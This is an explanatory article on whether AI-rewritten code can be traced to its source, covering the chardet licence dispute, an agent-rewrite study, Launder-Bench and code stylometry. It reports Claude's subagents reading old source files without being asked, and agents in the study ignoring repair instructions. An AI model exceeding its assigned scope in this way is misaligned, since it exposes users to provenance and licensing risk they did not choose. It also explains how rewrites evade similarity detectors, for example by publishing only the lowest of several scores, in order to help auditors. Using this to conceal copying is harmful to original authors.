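| 25 February | Two files about languages and training data | Blanchard asked for them |
| 26 February | `__init__.py` from two old versions, for the form of its functions | Claude, after Blanchard asked for a speed comparison |
| 27 February | All of `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` | Subagents, without being asked |

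Blanchard mentions three sessions in his summary in which subagents read old source code, but his log records five sessions with access to it, several at his request. In March he had written that he began "in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree". The repository was empty, but Claude fetched old files from elsewhere. Willison had already noticed one of these files in the published plan for the rewrite.

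The last entry in the table is the most serious, and Blanchard says it was exactly the kind of exposure he had been trying to avoid. The file has 567 lines and contains design patterns that go back to Mozilla's code. In his defence, Claude had written the new detection engine two days earlier, and the session on 27 February dealt only with compatibility for programs using old options. The log contains no session in which Claude opened the core detection files.

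These transcripts come from one side of the dispute, but they include several facts that hurt Blanchard's case, which makes them more credible than an unsupported assurance. They also provide information that the JPlag score could not.

Even a complete log leaves out what the model learned in training. Blanchard asked Claude to describe the old chardet from memory, without access to the code or the web. It correctly explained how two tables work together to check whether a series of bytes is valid in a given encoding. But it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several detectors and invented names for states that have only numbers in the real code. Claude seems to have remembered the design much better than the text. That kind of memory could influence a new program's structure without producing any runs of matching tokens.

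### Why Blanchard says the new version is not derivative

Blanchard first argues that almost none of the old text survives. In the later account, JPlag's maximum similarity is 1.30%, from three matches totaling 47 tokens. One match pairs two unrelated lists of imports, and another pairs each program's routine code for reading command-line options. The third pairs a list of language codes with a series of variables set to "false". Git, the system that stores the project's history, attributes no line of version 7.0.0 to Pilgrim, even with its most aggressive search for copied lines.

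Copydetect, a tool that uses winnowing, found an average similarity of 3.3% between the files of the two versions. The highest match, 59%, was for a three-line file that starts the program. Two smaller overlaps were more substantive: a method for recognising one family of encodings by counting zero bytes, and a table of encodings that can stand in for each other. Blanchard argues that anyone who solved the problem would arrive at both.

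He calls these three measures independent, but all of them detect text that survived the rewrite. A thorough rewrite evades all three, so their agreement adds little to the JPlag result.

His own table of scores also shows how misleading a low figure can be. Between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, the average JPlag similarity was just 3.3%, although the detection code carried over unchanged and Blanchard himself calls 6.0.0 a derivative. He had added so much new code for training language models that the shared part became a small fraction of the whole. Only the maximum, 80%, revealed the connection. Anyone who cites a JPlag score therefore needs to say which of the two it is. (The 1.29% was a maximum, the less flattering choice.)

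The second argument, about architecture, is stronger. The old versions ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each reading the bytes and updating its own confidence score. Version 7.0.0 runs 12 stages in sequence, each of which either returns an answer or narrows the list of candidates for the next. Blanchard also compared chardet with separately coded encoding detectors from Mozilla, Google and IBM. They check for the same markers first, discard impossible encodings and score the rest statistically. If separate developers keep arriving at these techniques, the *Altai* test would filter them out as dictated by the problem.

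Blanchard adds that he owns the copyright in most of what Claude read. Git attributes 510 of the 567 lines in `universaldetector.py` to him and 32 to Pilgrim. These counts are weaker evidence for his claim than they look, because Git attributes a line to the person who last changed it, so someone who reworded every line of a file would be listed as the author of all of it, even if someone else had designed it.

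Richard Fontana, a co-author of LGPLv3, wrote that he saw no current basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to be released under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected material from earlier versions in the new one, and nobody had proposed another workable theory of how the release broke the licence. Meeker writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that this analysis is probably right as far as copyright is concerned.

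Corbet makes the best argument against relying on the score. If a language model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a similarity checker would find almost nothing in common, yet most people would agree that the translation derived from the original. A low score therefore can't establish that a rewrite is independent. But a translation keeps the structure of the original, and a court applying the *Altai* test would look at structure as well as text. Blanchard's comparison of architectures therefore addresses Corbet's objection in a way that his JPlag score does not. However, Blanchard made that comparison himself, and Fontana's remark shows only that nobody had found surviving material, not that none exists.

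According to Blanchard, Claude took the era of each encoding, the pairing of encodings with languages and several compatibility settings from old chardet files. He considers this material factual or his own to license, and he may well be right. For a provenance audit, though, parts of chardet 7.0.0 derive causally from the old code, yet JPlag's maximum similarity score was 1.3%.

Some critics objected mainly to the name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code should have its own identity, and that Blanchard kept the name "chardet" because people trusted it. Blanchard replies that a new name would have left most users on a slower, less accurate version. Meeker treats this as a trademark question, which has no bearing on whether the code is a copy.

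Blanchard has since replaced the new version's permissive MIT licence with 0BSD, which places no conditions on users, to avoid the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated code. That change does not affect Pilgrim's objection. Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, and no lawsuit has become public. Blanchard notes that no court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite of this kind.

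### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original in view

To interpret the 1.29%, an auditor would need to know how often a rewrite made with access to the source scores that low. Moumoula and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg measured this on the six most popular copyleft Python projects on GitHub that had fewer than 15,000 lines of Python. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the original code. One person ran all the sessions, pasting in fixed requests and telling the agent to continue whenever it stopped, and never edited the code.

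The agents also had to produce working programs. For each project, Moumoula and colleagues wrote five or six checks that ran the original and the rewrite on the same input and compared the results. If a rewrite failed, the agent repaired it and tried again. The checks ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the originals, so a rewrite could pass and still behave differently from the original in untested code.

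In the first part of the study, five agents each rewrote a face-swapping program, Deep-Live-Cam, in three ways. All 15 rewrites eventually passed, and the first draft took a median of 18 minutes. The median JPlag similarity to the original was 64% when the request kept the file layout, 51% when it also asked for a different programming style, and 22% when it asked for a new architecture. JPlag therefore still recognised most of the lighter rewrites. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's rewrites scored between 8% and 22% on all three requests, and GPT-5.4 mini's highest score, 75%, was for the new architecture, because it left files from the original in the folder.

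The second part used only the request for a new architecture. Three agents (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus) each rewrote all six projects three times, which gave 54 rewrites. Of these, 42 scored below 25%, the threshold that Moumoula and colleagues chose for the analysis, and 34 of the 42 also passed the checks. The median score was 12.6%. The table gives the nine scores for each project:

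| Project | Purpose | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam | Swaps faces in video | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29.4% |
| Algo | Sets up a private network | 2.2% | 6.8% | 48.2% |
| AgenticSeek | Runs an autonomous agent | 5.7% | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| ChatTTS | Generates speech | 9.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% |
| PDFMathTranslate | Translates scientific papers | 4.8% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| Heretic | Removes refusals from language models | 5.5% | 26.0% | 80.4% |

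The same agent could score very differently on the same project with the same request. Claude's three rewrites of Algo, for example, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Moumoula and colleagues attributed 61% of the variation in the 54 scores to repetition of an identical set-up, 25% to the particular combination of project and agent, 14% to the project and 0.1% to the agent. These shares are rough because each set-up was run only three times, but they leave little doubt that one score is a poor predictor of the next.

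Part of this variation came from agents that did not follow their instructions. On Heretic, the repair of one rewrite raised its score from 11.2% to 80.4%, and files from the original remained in the finished version. On Algo, agents restructured three rewrites again during repair, when they were supposed to fix only the connections between parts. These failures do not explain all of the variation, since repetition still accounted for 52% of it when Moumoula and colleagues left out Heretic, and 54% when they used the scores from before repair.

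### Publishing only the lowest score

This variation matters because whoever publishes a rewrite chooses which version to publish. They could run an agent several times, keep the version with the lowest score, and report that score truthfully. Readers would have no way of knowing about the other attempts.

In this study, three attempts were enough for each of the 18 combinations of project and agent to produce at least one rewrite that scored below 25%. The lowest of the three scores never exceeded 17.2%. In 16 of the 18 combinations, at least one rewrite both scored below 25% and passed the checks.

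A simple calculation shows why. If a fraction *p* of rewrites scores below some threshold, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below the 25% threshold, so *p* is 78%, and the chance of at least one such score in three attempts is 99%. Only 6 rewrites, or 11%, scored below 5%, but ten attempts would produce at least one such score with a probability of about 69%. The median attempt in the study took less than an hour, including repair, so one person could easily make ten.

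Moumoula and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone given a similarity score as evidence ask how many rewrites there were and how the publisher chose this one. Even an honest answer shows only how unusual the score is, not whether the agent read the original.

### Details that a rewrite keeps

Rewrites of the same project did not resemble each other closely enough to reveal their common origin. The median similarity between two of them was 8.0%, compared with 3.0% for rewrites of different projects. Among pairs in which both rewrites scored below 15% against the original, the median was 5.5%.

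Moumoula and colleagues then looked for details that might survive a change of structure. From each original they collected a fingerprint, in this case a set of between 97 and 172 distinctive facts, such as outside libraries, unusual strings and numbers, and the names of settings. The retention of a program is the share of these facts that it also contains:

retention = facts found in both programs / facts in the original's fingerprint.

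Retention is the share of the facts in the original's fingerprint that a rewrite also contains. It averaged 48% across the 54 rewrites, while unrelated projects contained 13% of the same facts. The fingerprint also seemed to work where JPlag failed. Of the 42 rewrites that scored below 25% on JPlag, 93% kept more of the original's fingerprint than any unrelated project contained.

But the six independent versions, which had matched the rewrites in library overlap, contained on average 49.7% of a somewhat larger set of distinctive facts, while the rewrites contained 44.5%. The fingerprint had an AUROC of 0.40 for telling the two groups apart, no better than the 0.45 for library overlap.

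Moumoula and colleagues suggest why independent versions sometimes had more in common with the original than the agents' rewrites did. The agents had instructions to build a new architecture, so they moved away from the original's names and constants. The person who wrote the independent versions followed the usual conventions of the field, as the original's developers had. If that is right, a derived program that is deliberately made different can look less like its source than an independently written program does.

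All nine rewrites of Algo kept more of the fingerprint than the independent version, by an average of 31.5 points, and the rewrites of ChatTTS kept slightly more. On the other four projects, the independent version kept more than the average rewrite, by up to 28.7 points. Retention tended to be high where token similarity was high. Excluding Algo, none of the eight rewrites with a JPlag score below 6% kept more of the fingerprint than the independent version, so the fingerprint failed on most of the rewrites for which an auditor would need it.

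### How far to trust the independent versions

This result depends on six programs by one author, which Moumoula and colleagues call the weakest part of the study. The 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.15 to 0.67 for the fingerprint and from 0.28 to 0.65 for libraries. These data are compatible with a fingerprint that works moderately well or one that does worse than chance.

The author had also read the originals before writing the descriptions, the checks and the independent versions, so these are not clean-room versions by the standard that Pilgrim applied to chardet. The author may have unintentionally remembered a setting or an unusual constant, which would raise the retention of the independent versions and hide a real difference.

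Another condition, which had the opposite effect, was that Moumoula and colleagues accepted an independent version only if JPlag found no similarity at all with the original. Honest programmers face no such requirement, and it may have led the author to avoid natural choices that the original's developers had also made. It also means the study can't show how JPlag would score ordinary independent versions of the same program.

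After seeing the first retention results, the author extended all six independent versions because they were much smaller than the rewrites. For Deep-Live-Cam, this reversed the result, with the rewrites keeping 8.3 points more of the fingerprint than the independent version before the extension and 2.5 points less afterwards. The author did not consult the fingerprint while extending the programs, but the result is fragile because its sign depends on the size of one control program.

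The study therefore gives only weak evidence that no set of retained details could identify a rewrite. To test that, researchers would need several independent versions of each project, written by different people who had not read the original.

The choice of projects may matter too. In five of the six, much of the code consists of calls to machine-learning libraries, which independent versions also share. A program whose value lies in its own algorithms, like chardet, might leave more distinctive traces.

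### What high and low scores are worth

Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a high score is evidence of copying, but that a low score is evidence of neither copying nor independence. A high score is evidence of copying because separate programs rarely match. Among 1,215 pairs of rewrites of different projects, none scored above 10.5%. Copying is therefore the obvious explanation for a score of 60% between two large programs, but an auditor should first rule out shared third-party code and the habits of a model that may have written both, since GPT-4's solutions to student assignments showed that such habits can make programs similar.

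Low scores are different because rewrites and separate programs both produce them. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored no higher than 10.5% against their own original. The most that such a score could do for a claim of independence is easy to work out. Suppose that independent versions always score 10.5% or less, which is the most favourable case, while rewrites made with the source at hand do so in 22 of 54 cases, or 41%. An auditor who began by considering the two equally likely would then put the probability of independence at

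1 / (1 + 0.41) = 71%.

If the publisher could choose the lowest of three independent attempts, 79% of source-based rewrites would also reach this level, and the probability of independence would fall to 56%. A low score is therefore only weak evidence of independence, and almost none if the number of attempts is unknown.

Chardet's 1.29% is below the lowest of the study's 69 scores, 1.8%, which slightly favours Blanchard. But the comparison is rough, because he worked on a different kind of program with a larger model, and his 1.29% is a maximum, while the study's scores are averages of the two directions. Claude also wrote most of the new version without the old code in its folder, whereas the agents in the study always had the original. Moumoula and colleagues didn't test agents that had only a description to work from, so their data can't be used to estimate the score in that case.

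### Asahi Linux and the code its developers recognised

Another project, Asahi Linux, is changing its licence in the opposite direction. It adapts Linux to Apple's own processors, and had published most of its code under the MIT licence so that other free operating systems could use it. It is now moving all its code to version 2 or later of the GPL, a stronger copyleft licence than the LGPL. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) reported in mid-November 2026 that the change had begun but was not complete.

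Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the developers' explanation that others had tried to take over their work to make money from Linux on Apple computers. In extreme cases, these people had taken unfinished code from developers' personal copies of the project and published it without attribution, or it had been "lazily rewritten with LLM assistance to obfuscate its origin".

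It is unclear how the developers recognised the rewritten code. In the quoted statement, they say only that they "were made aware" of the attempts, and they name nobody and give no similarity score, matching detail or record of how the other code was produced. The word "lazily" suggests that obvious traces remained, but it could also describe the effort involved. The case is therefore evidence that developers now worry about such rewriting enough to change their licence, but not that anyone can reliably detect it.

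The new licence does not make copying easier to detect when a company denies it, which is the case that matters most. Slashdot also quotes the news site It's FOSS, which argues that copying is easier to spot when a product's source code has to be public. That helps when a company admits that its product derives from Asahi's code and publishes the source as the GPL requires. A company that claims to have written its own version would publish nothing, and Asahi would have to establish derivation before it could enforce the licence.

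Shared facts are also an especially acute problem in code for undocumented hardware. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Apple's computers reset their Thunderbolt controllers, the chips behind some of their ports, by changing a few bits in the middle of another component's memory range. The developers took some time to realise that these changes were not noise. Any other driver that resets the controllers has to change the same bits, so finding those changes in a competitor's code would not prove copying. But a competitor who discovered them independently should have records that an auditor could ask to see, such as traces of what Apple's software does, failed experiments and early versions of the driver.

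## Launder-Bench: tracing rewritten repositories to their sources

Moumoula and colleagues had only six independent programs, all by one author, to compare with their rewrites. Launder-Bench, which Hu and colleagues released in November 2026, has more than 1,200 independent programs, all existing public projects. It tests whether a detector can trace an AI rewrite to its source, and whether the rewrite matches its source more closely than separate projects that do similar work match each other.

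The sources are 282 repositories (software projects with all their files), 199 written mainly in Python and 83 mainly in Java. They include well-known projects such as Django and PyTorch, and the median repository has 412 files.

### How the agent rebuilt each project

A coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol first divided each project into units and described how each unit had to behave. New sessions of the agent then wrote the units from these descriptions, without access to the source, and assembled them into a new project. Some rewrites kept the original language, and others moved from Python or Java to JavaScript.

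To check the results, Hu and colleagues ran each original on a set of inputs and recorded its outputs. The agent ran its rewrite on the same inputs and repaired it where the outputs differed. A rewrite entered the benchmark only if it reproduced at least half of the outputs exactly, and 62% of the rewrites reproduced all of them. A small further check tested 12 rewrites on 72 new inputs. The originals handled 63 of these, and the rewrites matched them on 60.

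These tests cover only a small part of most projects. The median rewrite is about 1% the size of its source, so a typical one reproduces only some of what the original does. Chardet 7.0.0, by contrast, replaces a whole library.

The benchmark's labels can't account for what the model learned in training. GPT-5.6-Sol had probably seen many of these projects and their competitors, so a rewrite may also draw on a project that the benchmark treats as independent. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. Their tool searches a large collection of code for a snippet's source, and they limited it to exact copies and copies with changed names. In their view, a more heavily altered snippet may transform one source or generalise over many, so it has no single true source.

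### Ranking first is not enough

The benchmark sets two tasks. In the first, a detector scores two repositories, and a high score means that they probably share an origin. The task includes 1,128 pairs of a rewrite and its source, along with pairs of a rewrite and an independent project from the same field. It represents an audit in which the auditor already suspects a particular source. In the second task, which has 229 queries, the detector picks the source of a rewrite from 20 candidates or abstains. The other 19 candidates include independent projects from the source's field, and the rest are random projects.

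Picking the highest-scoring candidate is a poor way to establish derivation, because some candidate always ranks first, even if none is the source. Hu and colleagues therefore use the threshold described in the first section. This "reference band" is the highest score that any independent project from the same field gets against the source. Most sources have five such projects, and some have fewer. A detector earns credit in the second task only if the true source ranks first and scores above the band.

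One of the sources is jwcrypto, a Python library for signing and encrypting web data. Its independent competitors include joserfc, pyjwt, pyjwkest and jwskate. In the table below, the 0.948 and the 0.814 are a real band and a real score from the detector UniXcoder, and the other numbers are made up:

| Project | Similarity to jwcrypto | Similarity to the rewrite of jwcrypto |
|---|---|---|
| joserfc | 0.948 | 0.790 |
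| pyjwt | 0.930 | 0.800 |
| pyjwkest | 0.910 | 0.760 |
| jwskate | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| jwcrypto | | 0.814 |

The right-hand column correctly ranks jwcrypto first. But the left-hand column shows that a library can score 0.948 against jwcrypto without deriving from it. The rewrite's score of 0.814 is therefore no evidence that it derives from jwcrypto, so the detector earns no credit.

Another detector, CodeBERT, came much closer, scoring the same rewrite 0.9956 against a band of 0.9958. Scores this close to 1 for both a derived and an independent project leave very little room to tell them apart.

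### Results by type of detector

Eight detectors could process the whole benchmark. Four compare words, characters or overall statistics, and a fifth counts the types of statement and expression in each function. The other three use neural networks called encoders to turn stretches of code into lists of numbers, then compare the lists.

| Detector | What it compares | AUROC | Source ranked first | Credited |
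|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-set Jaccard | Which words occur | 0.288 | 0% | 0% |
| Character 5-grams | Runs of five characters | 0.412 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Statistical profile | Overall statistics of the code | 0.490 | 0% | 0% |
| TF-IDF | Word frequencies, with more weight on rare words | 0.493 | 5% | 0% |
| Syntax-tree counts | Types of statement and expression | 0.558 | 5% | 1% |
| CodeBERT | Encoder's numbers | 0.583 | 6% | 1% |
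| GraphCodeBERT | Encoder's numbers | 0.591 | 9% | 2% |
| UniXcoder | Encoder's numbers | 0.661 | 22% | 1% |

Random guessing would rank the source first in 5% of the queries, so UniXcoder did find some trace of the source in the rewrites. But that trace was rarely strong enough to rule out independent work. In the first task, only 2.3% of derived pairs scored above the band, compared with 0.4% of independent pairs. Syntax-tree counts put 12.4% of derived pairs above the band, but also 12.8% of independent pairs, so a match by this method was no evidence of derivation.

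The first four detectors did no better than chance, and token-set Jaccard did much worse. Project size is a likely reason, because this measure divides the number of distinct words that two projects share by the number that occur in either. If a small rewrite has 100 distinct words, all of which occur in its 10,000-word source vocabulary, the two projects score 100/10,000, or 1%. An independent project with 500 distinct words that shares only 30 of them with the rewrite scores higher, at 30/570, or about 5%.

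Hu and colleagues also ran five published clone detectors, but these could read only 60 to 368 of the 1,128 derived pairs. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.501 to 0.632. One detector, TACC, ranked the source first in 31% of queries, a higher rate than UniXcoder's, but it could read only 16 queries and so got five right.

### Why so few rewrites reach the band

If a rewrite resembled its source as much as another independent project from the same field would, then with five reference projects it would have a one in six chance of scoring the highest of the six. About 17% of rewrites would therefore exceed the band, and the share would be higher with fewer reference projects. But none of the eight detectors put more than 12.4% of rewrites above the band, which suggests that, by these measures, the rewrites resembled their sources less than independent projects did.

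This may be partly because the agent built the new projects with a different structure and different names. But the comparison is also uneven, because the band comes from two existing projects, usually both large, while a rewrite is typically a hundredth the size of its source and often in another language. A fairer band would use small independent programs in the rewrite's language, preferably written by the same agent from a description not taken from the source. Hu and colleagues describe such a control, but their reference bands use existing projects.

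Launder-Bench tests whether the untouched part of a large source hides the match. For 88 rewrites, it compares UniXcoder's scores against the whole source and against only the files that the behavioural tests use. If the rest of the source were the problem, the scores should have risen with only those files, but the median change was a drop of 0.033. Five rewrites did exceed the band, where none had before. Because the band still came from whole projects, this test does not settle whether the uneven comparison matters.

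It does help with another doubt, that the encoders read too little of each source. In the configuration that Hu and colleagues describe, an encoder takes 64 excerpts of up to 512 tokens from a repository, or at most 32,768 tokens, while the median source has about 350,000. An encoder could therefore miss the files that the agent had rebuilt, but narrowing the source to those files did not help much.

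Most of the loss seems to happen in the first reconstruction. In a separate experiment, the agent rewrote 40 Python projects and then rewrote its own rewrites twice more. After the first round, the median score was below the band for every detector. It fell further in the second round for three detectors, including UniXcoder, but the third round brought no clear further drop. The result also held when other models did the rewriting. In that test, 83% of valid rewrites by GLM-5.3 and 95% of those by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stayed below the band on all seven detectors used, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

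### Java projects rewritten in Java

Detectors did best on Java projects that stayed in Java. On these, UniXcoder's AUROC was 0.834, but only 9% of the rewrites, 7 of 78, scored above the band. Other detectors accepted more rewrites and also more independent projects:

| Detector | Rewrites above the band | Independent pairs above the band |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 9.0% | 0% |
| TF-IDF | 24.4% | 3.3% |
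| CodeBERT | 37.2% | 13.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 50% | 24.3% |

TF-IDF, which only counts words, arguably did best here. It found more than twice as many rewrites as UniXcoder, and a rewrite was about seven times as likely as an independent project to exceed TF-IDF's band. For GraphCodeBERT, a rewrite was only twice as likely. An auditor with a Java case could therefore treat a TF-IDF match above the band as moderate evidence, if the independent projects were well chosen.

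Staying in the same language was not enough to keep a rewrite recognisable, because no encoder placed a single Python-to-Python rewrite above the band. The Java projects whose rewrites remained recognisable were mostly small utility libraries, such as the Apache Commons family and the date library joda-time. Hu and colleagues note that the public interfaces of these rewrites kept words from the field, such as `Duration`, which they consider a plausible source of the remaining similarity. If so, this evidence has the same weakness as evidence from shared software libraries, since another date library may well use `Duration` too.

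### When the true source is missing

The share of credited queries doesn't measure false accusations, because it depends only on how the true source scored. A real auditor doesn't know which candidate is the source, or whether the source is among the candidates. Hu and colleagues tested for false accusations on 20 queries by removing the true source and leaving the other 19 candidates. A detector named the highest-scoring candidate if its score exceeded a threshold fixed for that type of rewrite, and otherwise abstained.

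| Detector | Source present: correct / wrong / abstained | Source removed: wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0 / 5 / 15 | 5 / 15 |
| UniXcoder | 1 / 1 / 18 | 2 / 18 |

When the source is removed, any answer is a false attribution. CodeBERT returned five answers in each condition, and all ten were wrong. UniXcoder correctly identified one source, but when that source was removed, it wrongly matched the code to another project. The test is too small to give reliable error rates, but it shows that a detector can fail to abstain when the source is missing, even with a threshold that allows it to.

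Accuracy falls as the list of candidates grows. When Hu and colleagues drew the competing projects at random, UniXcoder ranked the true source first in 84% of cases with two candidates, 42% with 20 and 7% with 1,382. The rewrites were the same each time, but a larger collection is more likely to contain an unrelated project that happens to score higher. The main task, which also used 20 candidates, was harder than the random version with 20 because some of its candidates came from the source's own field.

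A program can also have two sources. Hu and colleagues merged 31 pairs of rewrites, each pair into one project, and scored each project against both originals. Under TF-IDF, 25 of the 62 rewrites exceeded their source's band before merging. After merging, only 7 of the 62 comparisons did, and only one project exceeded the bands of both its sources. Comparing each project part by part might recover some of the lost matches, but they did not test that.

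### Words that the task requires

Much of the vocabulary that a rewrite shares with its source comes from the behaviour it has to reproduce. Hu and colleagues divided the word overlap between each rewrite and its source into words that also occurred in the purpose statement, the test inputs or the recorded outputs, and all other words. The first group made up 53% of the overlap in the median case. Its share was largest for Python projects rewritten in JavaScript, at 67%, and smallest for Python projects that stayed in Python, at 40%.

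In an additional run on jwcrypto, the agent rebuilt the library twice and then removed names left over from the original. The number of surviving words fell from 143 to 45, and the program still passed every test. The remaining words were field names prescribed by the public standards for signed and encrypted web data. Any library that follows those standards needs them, so they aren't evidence of copying.

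But the recorded outputs can also include an oddly worded error message or the result of a mistake, which an independent developer would have no reason to reproduce. The 53% therefore includes both words that the task requires and words that only this original requires. An auditor should discard the words that the task requires and look closely at the rest.

### Doubts about the controls and the counts

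Hu and colleagues screened the independent projects for copying but could not confirm that they were independent. Missing a copy can raise the band and hide real derivation, while discarding an independent project because it looks too similar can lower it. Since the band is a maximum, one project can determine the result. Removing the closest reference project for each source raised acceptance by syntax-tree counts from 11% to 17% of rewrites and from 13% to 17% of independent pairs.

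The paper's counts also suggest that some results rest on fewer cases than the full benchmark. UniXcoder accepted ten derived pairs, reported as 2.3%, which implies a total of about 434 pairs rather than 1,128. The counts for CodeBERT (32 pairs, reported as 7.4%) and GraphCodeBERT (45 pairs, reported as 10.4%) imply nearly the same total. If so, the percentages may still be right, but they would be less certain, and a credited share of 1% or 2% could mean only a handful of queries or fewer.

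The choice of detectors limits the conclusion more than either of these problems. All of them are static, meaning they read code without running it. The three encoders date from 2020 to 2022, and GraphCodeBERT ran without the data-flow information that distinguishes it from CodeBERT. The tests did not include JPlag, MOSS or the birthmarks Fedorov and colleagues used to recognise most of their rewritten Java files, though that rewriting was milder. The benchmark is strong evidence that these detectors fail on this kind of rewrite, but weaker evidence about detectors in general. No other group seems to have published a reply or tried a new detector on it yet.

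### Language models as detectors

None of the detectors was a language model that could read two projects and explain what they have in common. In January 2026, *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* called this use of language models encouraging but still unexplored. The closest tests since then have addressed somewhat different questions.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, applied 51 types of edit that preserve behaviour, such as renaming variables and converting loops, and measured how well 14 detectors still recognised matching programs. They report F1, a score that is high only if a detector finds most of the true matches and reports few false ones. These are some of the results for solutions to programming-contest problems:

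| Detector | F1 before the edits | F1 after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94% | 20% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 73% |
| Jev | 99.8% | 91% |

The first two are encoders trained for the task, and the other three are general models given only an instruction. The general models held up much better here. But on a collection of Java functions from real projects, they were at only 30% to 41% before any edits.

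A perfect score on this test would not show that a model is a good provenance auditor. Xu and colleagues asked the models whether two pieces of code perform a similar task, and they counted two contestants' separate solutions to the same problem as a match. The correct answer for Ana's and Chloe's functions would therefore be yes, although neither derives from the other.

*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) tested whether general models could tell if a person or an AI had written a piece of code. GPT-5-mini distinguished the two well, but several other models gave almost every sample the same answer. Telling the models which features to look for helped a Llama model and made GPT-5-mini worse. Who wrote the code is a different question from whether it was derived from other code, since an AI can write both a rewrite and an independent program. But the uneven results suggest that an auditor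 should test a language model judge on cases with known answers before using it, with the same model and instruction planned for the audit.

There seems to be no published test of whether a frontier model can tell if a rewritten project derives from a particular source. Such a model could run both programs and look for shared peculiarities, which no detector in the benchmark did. An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that this may be worthwhile. They had an agent rebuild 29 projects from recorded inputs and outputs, and 24 of the new programs matched the original's behaviour completely. When the agent had only a paragraph about each project's purpose, none of the 29 came close to matching.

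Some of that gap is trivial, because an agent that doesn't know the expected output format can hardly reproduce the outputs. But if the rest comes from arbitrary choices in the original, agreement on many of them would be hard to explain by chance. To use this as evidence, an auditor would have to run the source, the suspected rewrite and several independent projects on inputs with no obviously correct output, and check whether the source and the rewrite share answers that the independent projects don't give.

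## Identifying authors by style, in code and in prose

Unlike the detectors described so far, stylometry compares a work with a person's habits, such as a preference for short sentences or for one kind of loop, rather than with another work. It needs other samples by each possible author but no copy of the source, which makes it useful for detecting ghostwriting. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) describes a professor who suspects that someone from last year's class wrote a current student's assignment. If the assignment has changed since then, MOSS and JPlag have little to match, but the former student's habits may still be recognisable.

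### How stylometry attributes a text

An analyst first chooses features, which are things to count or measure. Good features differ between writers but stay much the same when one writer changes subject. In prose, analysts often count function words such as "the", "but" and "which", because these appear in writing on any subject and writers seldom think about them. Analysts also count character *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive characters, like the *k*-grams in MOSS. These counts reflect word endings, spelling and punctuation.

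The next step is to compare the unknown text with samples by known authors. A classic method for this is Burrows' Delta, which dates from 2002. Suppose that either Ana or Chloe wrote an anonymous letter, and the analyst has other letters by both. With made-up numbers, the rates per 1,000 words might be:

| Word | Average writer | Standard deviation | Anonymous letter | Ana | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
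| the | 50 | 10 | 60 | 65 | 45 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| which | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Delta first converts each rate into a standard score, so that a very common word like "the" doesn't swamp the others:

*z* = (rate − average) / standard deviation.

The anonymous letter's scores are 1, −1 and 1. Ana's are 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and Chloe's are −0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Delta is the average absolute difference between two sets of scores. It is 0.5 between the letter and Ana, and (1.5 + 2.5 + 1.5)/3, or about 1.8, between the letter and Chloe, so the method attributes the letter to Ana. In practice, the method uses many more words.

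When there are thousands of features, analysts usually train a classifier instead. They give a learning program samples labelled by author, and it finds which combinations of features distinguish one author from another. They then run the classifier on the text whose author is unknown.

### Whose habits, and not which source

A style match is evidence of who wrote something, not of what sources they used. If Ana writes a second function from scratch, it will probably have the same habits as her first, although neither derives from the other. If a model rewrites her first function, the result derives from her code but may have only the model's habits. Stylometry would link Ana's two functions and could miss the rewrite.

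A stylistic match can still give an auditor a lead. If one file in Chloe's project has Ana's coding habits and the rest of the project doesn't, the auditor has a reason to search Ana's code for a source. If the search finds a candidate, comparing it with Chloe's file could establish that her file was derived from it.

### Naming one programmer among 250

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues built their classifier from layout, lexical and syntactic features. Layout features include the use of tabs and empty lines, and lexical features include the words in the code and the average line length. Syntactic features come from the syntax tree, a diagram of how a program's parts fit inside one another. The tree for Ana's `total = total + v` has an addition below an assignment, while Chloe's `s += x` does the same job with a single operation that adds and assigns. Renaming the variables changes neither tree.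 Pairs of directly connected points in the tree were the most informative features.

The full set had about 120,000 features for 250 programmers, and the researchers kept 928 that helped tell the programmers apart. Their classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree runs a series of yes-or-no tests on the features and votes for one programmer, and the classifier picks the programmer with the most votes.

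The programs came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems. When people work on different problems, a classifier can learn what they work on rather than how they write. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, trained a similar classifier to name the repository a Java file came from, and it was right 95% of the time. But files in one repository share a subject and often libraries, so that figure does not show that the classifier recognised anyone's style.

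In the contest data, each programmer had nine programs, averaging 70 lines. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained on eight and tested on the ninth.

| Programmers | Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 250, from 2014 | The same nine for everyone | 95.1% |
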